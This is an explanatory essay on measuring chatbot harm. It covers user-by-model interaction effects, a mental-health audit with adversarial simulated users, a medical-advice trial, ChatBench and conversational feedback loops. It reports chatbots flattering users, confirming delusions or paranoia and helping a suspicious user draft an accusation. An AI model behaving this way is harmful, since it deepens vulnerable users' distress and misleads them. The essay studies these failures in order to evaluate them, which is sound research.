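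A reliable ranking also does not identify the best model for each person. Suppose one model is safer than another by 2 points on average. The difference for an individual user varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(2 + 2), or 2 points. If those differences are normally distributed, the model that is safer on average is more harmful for about 16% of users. Testing thousands of users would make the ranking almost perfectly reliable but would not change that 16%.

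### Why the same pair has to meet more than once

If each user talks to each model once, researchers can't separate the model-by-user term from error. Someone who does unexpectedly badly with one chatbot may be a poor match for it or may have had a bad day. In the example, they would see a combined variance of 8 and couldn't tell that 2 came from the pairing and 6 from chance.

The psychologist David Kenny dealt with the same problem in the *social relations model*, a method for studying how people behave towards or judge one another. For example, Ann's trust in Bob has three parts. Ann may trust people in general, most people may trust Bob, and Ann may trust Bob more than those two facts would predict. Kenny calls the last part the relationship effect. To estimate the first two, researchers need several people to judge several others. To separate the third from a passing mood, they need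 to measure Ann's trust in Bob more than once.

If each pair has two conversations, a stable pairing effect is the same in both, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. The differences then have a variance of 6 + 6, or 12, and half of that is the error variance. Subtracting 6 from the combined variance of 8 leaves 2 for the pairing.

Repetition matters even more when judging a single pair. Suppose a user scores 3 points worse with a model than the user's average and the model's average predict. After one conversation, the best estimate of the stable part of that gap is a quarter of it, or 0.75 points, because the pairing accounts for 2 of the 8 units of variance. If the average over nine conversations were still 3 points worse, the best estimate would be 2.25 points.

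A second conversation with a real person is not an exact repeat, because the person remembers the first and the system may have stored it. Researchers can avoid this by using a simulated user and deleting the first conversation before starting again.

Researchers also need more than one model. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that a study with a single AI partner can't identify the pairing term. If everyone uses GPT-4o, a person who does well may be good with chatbots in general or may work especially well with GPT-4o, and repeating the conversation won't show which.

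### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl had already encountered this limit in an experiment on reasoning. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23.

Riedl and Rosas used *item response theory*, which estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and report that the two were statistically distinct. Their evidence was a difference of 50.9 (standard error 10.2) between versions of the analysis on a measure of how well each predicts new answers.

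People improved with AI even on questions that it couldn't solve alone, and those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the ones it could solve (a correlation of 0.80). The ability to work with AI was therefore more than a willingness to copy correct answers. *Theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people with a stronger theory of mind are better at inferring what the AI doesn't know and adapting what they tell it.

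This is an interaction between the person and access to AI, and it doesn't establish one between the person and the choice of model. The 6-point gap between the two models is a main effect, and someone who is good with GPT-4o may be just as good with Llama. If so, a company could measure users' skill with one chatbot and apply the result to another.

People with lower ability gained the most from AI, although those with higher ability still did best overall. The larger gain could partly depend on the scale used to measure improvement. Item response theory usually uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The same improvement on that scale would raise one person from 50% to 73% correct but another only from 90% to 96%. Riedl and Rosas report that the underlying process looked additive, because allowing the AI's benefit to depend on the particular combination of user and question difficulty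 didn't improve the predictions.

The experiment measured correct answers rather than harm. Still, it gives reason to doubt that testing how well people reason alone would identify those likely to come to harm with a chatbot.

### Pairing personalities

An experiment on advertising provides more direct evidence that the same change to a system can affect users differently. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, had 1,258 people create adverts for a think tank with an AI partner running on GPT-4o. They measured each person's Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and instructed each AI to act as if it were high or low in each trait, with the level chosen at random. The pairs had 40 minutes and produced 7,266 adverts, which 1,168 other people rated.

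With five human traits and five AI traits, there were 25 possible interactions for each outcome. After correcting for the number of tests, the three largest for overall quality were:

| Person's trait | AI's trait | Interaction coefficient | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | −0.670 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | −0.525 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −0.424 | 0.26 |

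Ju and Aral scaled the human traits from 0 to 1, so each coefficient compares people at opposite ends of a scale. The first coefficient means that the effect of changing the AI from low to high conscientiousness was 0.39 standard deviations worse with the most extraverted people than with the least extraverted. For two people half the scale apart, the difference would be about 0.2 standard deviations.

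Ju and Aral conclude that extraverted people with a conscientious AI produced the worst adverts. An interaction coefficient alone can't establish that, because it is a difference between two differences. A coefficient of −0.67 could come from a crossover, in which the conscientious AI changed the score by +0.20 for the least extraverted people and by −0.47 for the most extraverted. It could also come from changes of −0.10 and −0.77, in which case everyone would do better with the less conscientious AI. Distinguishing these cases requires the main effects. Averaged over all users, the conscientious AI did lower the quality of the text.

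The experiment could detect interactions without repeated meetings because many people share a trait. A bad day can affect one extravert's adverts, but these effects largely average out over hundreds of people. The result therefore applies to extraverts as a group and can't show whether a particular extravert would do badly with a conscientious AI next week.

Only the AI's traits were randomly assigned, so something that tends to accompany extraversion, such as a person's type of job, could explain why extraverts responded differently. The instructions changed the AI's language only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures that Ju and Aral designed to detect each trait. In the three pairings above, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more, which may have let weak ideas go unchallenged. The same people also rated how well the teamwork had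 gone, and none of the 25 interactions for those ratings remained statistically significant after the correction. A company that asked users whether they liked working with its AI could therefore miss a pairing that made their work worse.

All the AIs in this experiment were versions of one model with different instructions, so the interactions are between people and systems.

### Nine chatbots and 30 simulated users

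*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) crossed many models with many kinds of simulated user and repeated each combination, which neither experiment above did. Its method, SIM-VAIL, tests how chatbots respond to people with psychiatric vulnerabilities.

The instructions for each of the 30 user profiles paired one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The intents were to have a belief confirmed, get permission for something risky, get reassurance that allows avoidance, depend on the chatbot emotionally, play down symptoms, or glorify them. For example, one user with psychosis senses hidden signals and wants the chatbot to agree that this is a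 special gift.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to stay in character and try to draw out a harmful response without openly asking for help with self-harm, violence or crime. It played each of the 30 profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. A conversation lasted up to ten turns and ended early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each whole conversation for "concerning behavior" from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

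Psychosis and mania produced the highest scores and OCD the lowest. The average chatbot score also depended on the combination of vulnerability and intent. Users with OCD generally received safer replies, except when they sought emotional dependence or help with a risky action. This is an interaction between two features of the user, so it would exist even if all nine chatbots behaved identically. An evaluator therefore can't test each diagnosis with one intent and assume the results hold for other intents.

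Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users who had no psychiatric vulnerability, and the chatbots' scores were lower. They conclude that the risk was specific to vulnerable users. However, the healthy users also had milder problems, so the lower scores may partly reflect lower stakes rather than the absence of vulnerability. In the avoidance conversations, for instance, the user with depression was skipping therapy, while the healthy user might be putting off a difficult email.

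Twenty-seven doctors checked the automated scores by rating individual exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. Their ratings correlated 0.49 with the scores a model gave the same exchanges, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The automated scores were therefore about as good as a second doctor's opinion, but the doctors often disagreed about what was harmful.

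### How much depended on the combination

Weilnhammer and colleagues report an *F* value for each factor and interaction. *F* is the variation associated with a factor, per degree of freedom, divided by the variance between repeats of the same combination. The degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons, which is 8 for nine chatbots. Multiplying *F* by the degrees of freedom gives the factor's *sum of squares*, the total variation associated with it, in units of the variance between repeats.

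| Source of variation | *F* | Degrees of freedom | *F* × degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 102.40 | 8 | 819 |
| Vulnerability | 105.72 | 4 | 423 |
| Intent | 26.68 | 5 | 133 |
| Vulnerability × intent | 17.42 | 20 | 348 |
| Chatbot × vulnerability | 4.65 | 32 | 149 |
| Chatbot × intent | 2.31 | 40 | 92 |
| Chatbot × vulnerability × intent | 1.60 | 160 | 256 |
| Repeats of the same combination | – | 540 | 540 |

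The three rows that describe only the user's profile add up to about 905, slightly more than the 819 for the chatbot. The two-way interactions between chatbot and user add up to 241, but this is only about half of the full interaction. The three-way term, which Weilnhammer and colleagues report in their supplementary material, adds another 256. It measures how much a chatbot's weakness with a particular vulnerability depends on the user's intent. The full chatbot-by-profile interaction is therefore 497, or 18% of the total, compared with 30% for the chatbot and 33% for the profile.

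The 497 overstates the interaction, because chance alone gives *F* a value of about 1. The interaction has 232 degrees of freedom, so its sum would be about 232 even if every chatbot responded to the profiles in the same way. Subtracting that leaves 265. Most of this, about 169, comes from the two-way terms, and the other 96 comes from the three-way term. Chance accounts for only 8 of the chatbot's 819 and 29 of the profile's 905.

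Cronbach's worry about endless interactions applies here. The three-way term is statistically significant, so a table of chatbots by diagnosis would be incomplete. Adding the user's age or language could reveal further interactions, but every new trait multiplies the number of conversations needed. With five traits of five levels each, the same design would take 3,125 × 9 × 3 = 84,375 conversations. A study could perhaps run that many with simulated users, but hardly with patients.

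Generalizability theory can turn these results into advice about how many users to test. If the nine chatbots and 30 profiles are treated as random samples of the chatbots and profiles that matter, the *F* values imply variances of about 1.11 for the chatbot, 1.08 for the profile and 0.38 for their interaction, with the variance between repeats set to 1. The interaction is roughly a third as large as either main effect. Reliability would then be as follows:

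| Conversations per chatbot | Reliability for ranking | Reliability against a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 profile, once | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1 profile, 90 times | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 30 profiles, 3 times each | 0.98 | 0.95 |

SIM-VAIL's overall ranking of these chatbots is therefore very stable, as long as the profiles, the simulated user and the scoring stay the same. A test with a single profile would be much less reliable, even with the same number of conversations. These figures are rough because nine chatbots are too few to estimate a variance precisely, and because clinicians chose the profiles deliberately rather than at random. The variation between repeats may also differ from one chatbot to another.

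None of these figures divides the harm among its causes, for the reasons Lewontin gave. The 30 profiles also count equally, although far more people have depression than mania, so the averages don't estimate how often each chatbot fails in ordinary use.

The study's users were simulated, so nobody could be harmed and the scores measure only the chatbots' behaviour. The simulated users were also trying to make the chatbots fail, whereas a real person with depression might change the subject, close the app or call a friend. Persistent pressure could exaggerate the differences between chatbots if some give in to it and others don't, or hide them if most eventually do. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the chatbots through developer APIs rather than the consumer apps, and so without the memory and safeguards that a company may add to its app.

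### A model that scored low for every profile

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average score of 1.02, where 1 is the lowest possible. The next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest. Over 90 conversations, an average of 1.02 means Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores totaled only about 2 points above the minimum. Even if all of those points came from one profile, that profile's average would stay below 2. The model therefore can't have behaved badly throughout with any group of users.

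Claude also contributes to the interaction without creating a crossover. It scores close to 1 for every profile, so its score barely depends on the user, while the other chatbots get worse with mania and psychosis. The gap between Claude and the others therefore widens for those users, as the gap between models A and B widens for trusting users in the invented example. Someone choosing among the nine chatbots on these scores could pick Claude without knowing anything about the user.

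Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, and another Claude model had scored the conversations, so the first test could have favoured Sonnet 4.5. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore tested it again with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its average rose to 1.90, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received in the first test. They didn't retest the other chatbots this way, so the two scores come from different judges. But the rise suggests that Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score depended partly on which models played the users and scored the conversations.

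The average also hides occasional lapses. A model that scored each exchange separately gave at least one of Claude's replies a 7 or higher in two of the 90 conversations. Scores for whole conversations were more lenient, perhaps because that judge's input included the context around each reply.

Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 were also fairly consistent, but their scores were high across most profiles. Scores for GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the two Gemini models depended more on the user. A company choosing among those five would need to compare their scores for the kinds of people it expects to serve, because the model with the best average score could be a poor choice for users with mania.

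## Whether tests of the model alone predict harm in use

Researchers can check whether a test of the model alone predicts what happens in use by giving the same problems to the model by itself, to people who use it and to people who don't. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial of this kind on medical advice with 1,298 adults in the UK.

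Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge.

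The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies that a little under half of its answers included a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. People were worse at identifying relevant conditions with the models than without them, although a health service that had tested only the models would have expected them to help.

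### Where the right answers got lost

The conversations show how often a model mentioned a relevant condition to the user at any point.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The average rate across the three models fell from 95% to 69% when the models had to work from what users told them. It then fell to 34.5% or less in the users' final answers, so at least half of the conversations in which the model succeeded did not lead to a successful final answer.

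Fixing only the first loss would have helped less than these figures suggest. If the models had named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and users had still kept only half of those suggestions, about 48% of final answers would have included a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group. If users had instead kept every relevant suggestion the models actually made, the share would have been 69%.

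Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

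Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. The users' final lists were shorter, and 38.7% of the conditions on them were relevant, so users did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. As with the law school questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, much of the difficulty was in telling good suggestions from bad ones.

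Users contributed to the first loss by leaving out symptoms. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, which is why doctors ask questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same. The study randomly assigned people to five versions of a system running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users decide what to mention, while the other four drew out more information, for example with follow-up questions. The diagnoses of those four were on average 27.57% more accurate. All five versions used the same model, so a company could recover part of the loss caused by users' omissions by changing the system's instructions.

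The user's training probably also matters. In a trial with 68 medical students (*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*), those with AI gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students know which findings are worth mentioning and can judge a list of diagnoses. But this trial used different cases and tasks from Bean and colleagues' trial, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference in results came from training.

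### What newer models might change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and far better models have since replaced the three they tested. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. By their figures, even a model that never made a medical error would leave many users without the right answer if it didn't ask about missing symptoms or make its best suggestion stand out.

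Some tests of later models replace the user with a written or simulated patient. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models that scored 50% to 67% when they received a standardised medical record. In 40% of the failures, the model hedged or gave general advice although it already had enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that doctors would have considered decisive. A test that supplies complete records can't detect these faults in the model's side of the conversation. They became more common when the patient described symptoms vaguely.

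*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test with written cases in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) looked for such failures in several recent models, including GPT-5.3 Instant. Its title indicates that the measured failure rate depended partly on the test's format. A static score can therefore estimate harm poorly even before a user is involved, because wording the same case differently would have changed the score.

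The trial also does not show what people would do when actually ill. The participants were acting, earned £2.25 each and faced no harm if they chose wrongly. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic. This weakness is common. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, experiments on whether people follow chatbots' medical advice have relied largely on what people say they intend to do.

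### Benchmark scores and people's results

Developers often cite results on medical licensing questions as evidence that a model is good at medicine. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in the medical scenarios they gave users, and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

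*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a closer comparison by giving models and users the same questions. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question 50 times alone. People recruited online answered some questions unaided and others after chatting with one of the models, and earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. The dataset has 7,336 conversations.

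The static test's format affected how well it predicted people's accuracy. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as leaderboards often require, its scores differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when Chang and colleagues let the model answer freely, as a chatbot would. Evaluators can therefore remove much of the error by changing the format, without recruiting participants.

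The free-text test also identified the better model but exaggerated its advantage. Without a user, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Its lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question themselves first. Adding a user reduced the gap by 16 or 20 points, which is an interaction effect. A company deciding whether to run a small model on people's phones could reject it because of a difference in test accuracy that its users would hardly notice.

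The gap shrank because people using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%, while people using Llama did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%. This difference arose partly because Llama made more mistakes for users to catch.

Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself. People using it still gave more than 300 wrong answers to these questions. GPT-4o had provided the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong one in 21%. The main cause was that people asked something different from the original question, often leaving out a necessary detail. Users ignored correct answers less often than in the medical trial, perhaps because they could compare the chatbot's reply with four printed options.

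People in this study did benefit from AI. When they attempted a question first, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But this study compared using AI with working unaided, whereas the medical trial's control group could search the internet. Whether a model appears to harm its users depends on what they would otherwise have used, and a test of the model alone doesn't include that comparison.

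The static test was also poor at predicting which questions people would get wrong when using the model. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if the two differed only by chance. A developer who placed warnings based on the model's own errors would miss many of the users' errors.

### Simulated users

Simulated users could make interactive evaluation almost as cheap as a static test if they make the same mistakes as people. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a model playing each patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people. They were also too alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

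The simulated patients' results also didn't show which scenarios real people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients chose the right action 10 points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios. The trial included only three models, so it couldn't test whether simulated patients would rank models correctly.

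Chang and colleagues tried to improve a simulated user. They instructed GPT-4o to play a person with a question to answer, trained it on real people's conversations about 237 questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on each question correlated with the accuracy of real people using the same model.

| | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8B |
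|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| With a simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| With a simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, adding a simulated user made the predictions worse. The simulated user rarely made the mistakes people make, so it overestimated how well they would do. Training corrected much of this, but for Llama the gain over the static test was only 0.04. The training data included conversations with both of the tested models, so the result shows that the simulated user can handle new questions but not that it can handle a new model, which an evaluator would usually need.

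Other researchers have checked whether simulated users seem realistic, which is easier than checking whether they predict results with real users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test how models treat users in simulated conversations of up to six turns. They chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user because five experts rated it the most realistic of six candidates. In a later check, reviewers found the simulated user somewhat or very realistic in 81% of sampled conversations. But Bean and colleagues' simulated patients might also have seemed realistic, even though they coped much better than real ones.

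The instructions given to simulated users can make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were trying to get the right answer, and they made the models look more helpful than they were. ImpactBench's simulated users, like SIM-VAIL's, try to make the model fail. Reviewers judged that ImpactBench's users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of conversations. Such a test may show the worst that a model will do, but it could make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is.

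### The same advice for a more vulnerable user

A static test can account for the user without simulating one, by giving the judge a description of the person who will read the advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of the invented users.

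For highly vulnerable users, the average rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users of low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose slightly. For example, advice to pay off a credit card before saving might suit someone with a steady income but leave someone about to lose their job without cash.

The judge was an AI, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its ratings against experts' ratings. It could have marked down any advice once it read about a person's debts and illnesses. A second experiment provides some evidence against this. The researchers included up to five facts about the user in the question, so that the model could adapt its answer. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, which suggests that the judge was responding to the advice as well as to the profile. A gap of about one point remained between the ratings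 for the particular user and for a generic one.

The researchers chose the facts either by asking professionals what was most relevant or by asking AI users what they would be likely to mention. The two lists were very similar, and which one the researchers used made no significant difference. But people may disclose less in practice than they say they would, as the medical trial's incomplete first messages suggest.

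The ratings fell for all three models in both subjects. Ignoring vulnerability therefore made every model look too safe for these users, but that isn't evidence that anyone would choose the wrong model as a result. The experiment also didn't measure harm, since nobody acted on the advice.

### When a model's ability overstates the danger

In the medical trial, users failed to benefit from information the models could provide. The same difficulty can protect the public when the information is dangerous. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core set of tasks.

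Anyone who inferred from the benchmark scores that novices would do much better would have overestimated the risk from those models. The result doesn't rule out a smaller effect, and it applies to models from mid-2025. Static scores can thus overstate risk as well as understate it, so a regulator can't correct them by always assuming that the true risk is greater.

### What static tests do well

Static tests are still the fastest way to compare many models. Huang and colleagues gave 26 models the 969 opening messages in EUDAIMONIA and checked more than 80,000 combinations of reply and rule. Time is a larger problem for human trials than expense. Bean and colleagues paid participants only about £2,900 in total, but their results appeared 16 months after they had finished collecting data, when people were already using other models.

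Repeating the same input can also reveal faults that a trial would find only by luck. Bean and colleagues noticed the contradictory advice about a brain haemorrhage because two participants happened to write almost the same message. A static test could send that message a thousand times and count how often the model recommends a dark room. The tester doesn't need to know who the user is, because that advice is dangerous for anyone with those symptoms. The same is true of content that is bad for any reader.

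Where the harm depends on the reader, researchers can first validate a static test against results from people, as AnthroBench did for human-likeness. ChatBench provides the data for a similar check on accuracy. Chang and colleagues used these data to find a better static format and measure the error that remained.

Other researchers can repeat a published test, but developers can also train models on it. Huang and colleagues released their opening messages in May 2026 and kept a set of longer conversations private. Four of the models they tested came out in September. These models ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests that their good scores didn't come merely from training on the published messages.

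### From the opening message to later replies

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a rule violation in the first reply predicts more violations later in the same conversation. They took 90 opening messages, each with replies from three models, and had a simulated user continue each conversation for three more exchanges. The simulated user knew nothing about the rules but, unlike in their test with recorded conversations, could react to what the model had written.

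When the first reply broke a rule, the model broke the same rule again in 82.4% of cases. When the first reply was clean, the model broke the rule later in 45.9% of cases. A later violation was therefore 1.79 times as likely when the first reply broke the rule. Testing the first reply is useful for finding models that misbehave persistently, but a clean first reply is weak evidence that the rest will be clean. If half of the first replies were clean, more than a third of the cases with later violations would have begun with a clean reply.

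The 45.9% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues selected messages and rules for which at least one of the same three models, or ChatGPT in the original conversation, had already broken the rule. Comparing the two percentages is more informative than looking at either alone.

Across whole models, the correlation of 0.73 between the ranking on opening messages and the ranking on longer recorded conversations also allows serious mistakes. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and by Huang and colleagues' figures, 22 of those pairs changed order between the two rankings. Of those 22, 13 included Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The three best models on opening messages were also the three best in longer conversations, so someone choosing from the top of the list would have been safe, but someone choosing between the two models below would not. The table shows how often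 each broke at least one rule.

| | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 76.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse in the longer conversations mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech much more often. The comparison may favour GPT-4o, because the earlier replies in those conversations came from ChatGPT and the researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean. Even so, a buyer could not have learned from a static test of opening messages that the models' ranking might reverse in longer conversations.

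### Predicting rank and predicting level

Tests that rank models in nearly the same order can still differ on how bad the models are. Huang and colleagues had three AI judges score the same replies to opening messages. The judges' rankings had correlations of at least 0.96, but GPT-5.4 scored every model 2 to 13 points more harshly than Claude Opus 4.6 did. If a regulator approved models that broke no more than 30% of the rules, four of the 26 models would pass with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and two would pass with GPT-5.4.

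ImpactBench has the same problem, although its conversations are interactive. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues scored ten models on 809 behaviours from 26 benchmarks, in 48,540 conversations. The models avoided harmful behaviours in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for them, with individual models ranging from 29.8% to 68.4%. These averages count every conversation equally, so a benchmark with many behaviours has more influence. Counting every benchmark equally changes the order of only four of the 45 pairs of models, but it lowers every model's score by 2 to 8 points. With a pass mark of 60%, four models would pass if conversations were counted equally, and one would pass if benchmarks were.

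Even the ranking of models depends on which harm matters to the buyer. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared the models' ranking on each benchmark with their ranking on all the others, and for harmful behaviours the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.9. GPT-5.6 Terra was the best overall, but Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at avoiding behaviours that encourage emotional dependence, so the overall ranking would mislead a company that runs a companion app.

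Researchers need results from people to turn a static score into an estimate of harm. The simplest method assumes that harm in use equals *a* + *b* × the static error rate, with the same *a* and *b* for every model. Static tests then rank the models correctly as long as *b* is positive. In ChatBench, two models differed by 25 points when tested alone. They differed by 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, so *b* was 9/25, or 0.36. For people who had tried the question first, the difference was 5 points, so *b* was 5/25, or 0.2. The same improvement in a model's static score would therefore have helped the first group almost twice as much. These results can't show that the relationship is linear, because a line can pass through any two points. Testing it would require people to use at least one more model, and a new model could still depart from the line, as Claude Opus 4.6 did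 from the general pattern in EUDAIMONIA.

Predicting harm from a stress test also requires knowing how often the tested situation arises. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading their failure rates as estimates for ordinary use, and they measured behaviour rather than its effects on people. Suppose a model fails in 40% of conversations where a distressed user pushes for a harmful answer. On a service where one conversation in 1,000 is like that, the model fails 0.4 times per 1,000 conversations. On a service where one in 50 is, it fails 8 times per 1,000. If a regulator tolerates 5 harms per 1,000 conversations, the first service would be within the limit. The second would exceed it only if more than five in eight of the failures hurt someone, which neither benchmark measures.

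## When model and user change each other during a conversation

An interaction effect combines traits that stay the same during a conversation. In the invented example, trusting users are as trusting at the end of a conversation with model B as they were at the start. But with feedback, each message shapes the next. A user who checks every answer at first may have stopped checking by the twentieth, and the model's later replies depend on everything both have written.

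Suppose that a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues went to lunch without him:

1. He adds that he may be overthinking it. The model replies that it does sound deliberate.
2. He is now surer and lists other slights. The model's input now includes his list and its own first reply, and it tells him that he has found a pattern.
3. He writes that his colleagues are plotting against him. The model helps him draft an accusation.

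The model's first two replies partly caused the user's third message, and his earlier messages partly caused those replies. Anyone who read only the third turn would miss this and see a paranoid user and a model that went along with him.

This can turn a common statistical precaution into a mistake. Suppose researchers randomly assign people like him to an agreeable or a cautious model and rate their suspicion from 0 to 10. Their second messages average 5 with the agreeable model and 3 with the cautious one, and their final suspicion averages 6 and 3. The agreeable model has raised final suspicion by 3 points. A researcher who wanted to be fair to the model might compare only people whose second messages were equally suspicious. If the agreeable model adds 1 point after the second message and the cautious one adds nothing, this comparison finds a difference of 1 point. It leaves out the other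 2 points because the agreeable model had already added them by the second message, which the researcher held fixed.

The people in that comparison also differ in ways the researcher can't see. Someone who wrote a mild second message despite an agreeable reply was probably less suspicious to begin with than someone who wrote the same message after a cautious reply. The agreeable model could therefore look harmless, or even helpful.

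*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the problem with a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned a rude chatbot in an experiment. The therapist soon steers the conversation back to civility, while the troll answers with an insult and the rudeness escalates. Researchers can use random assignment to measure the effect of giving people the rude chatbot, but random assignment by itself isn't enough to measure the effect of a rude conversation, because how rude the conversation becomes depends on who is taking part.

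Fresh and Shin therefore separate the effect of a chatbot's *policy*, the rule by which it responds to whatever the user writes, from the effect of any single message. A buyer choosing between two models needs to know only the policy's effect, which includes any harm the model does by changing the user. An ordinary randomised trial can measure this effect. To find out which reply caused the harm, researchers have to intervene partway through the conversation or make further assumptions.

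### How feedback can create an interaction effect

Feedback and interaction effects are different things, but the first can produce the second. Suppose that a guarded model echoes 20% of the suspicion in a user's message and an agreeable model echoes 80%. A careful user's suspicion then rises by 10% of what the reply expressed, and a trusting user's by 50%. If everyone starts with a suspicion of 1, it grows as follows:

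| User and model | After one exchange | After five exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Careful user, guarded model | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Careful user, agreeable model | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Trusting user, guarded model | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Trusting user, agreeable model | 1.40 | 5.38 |

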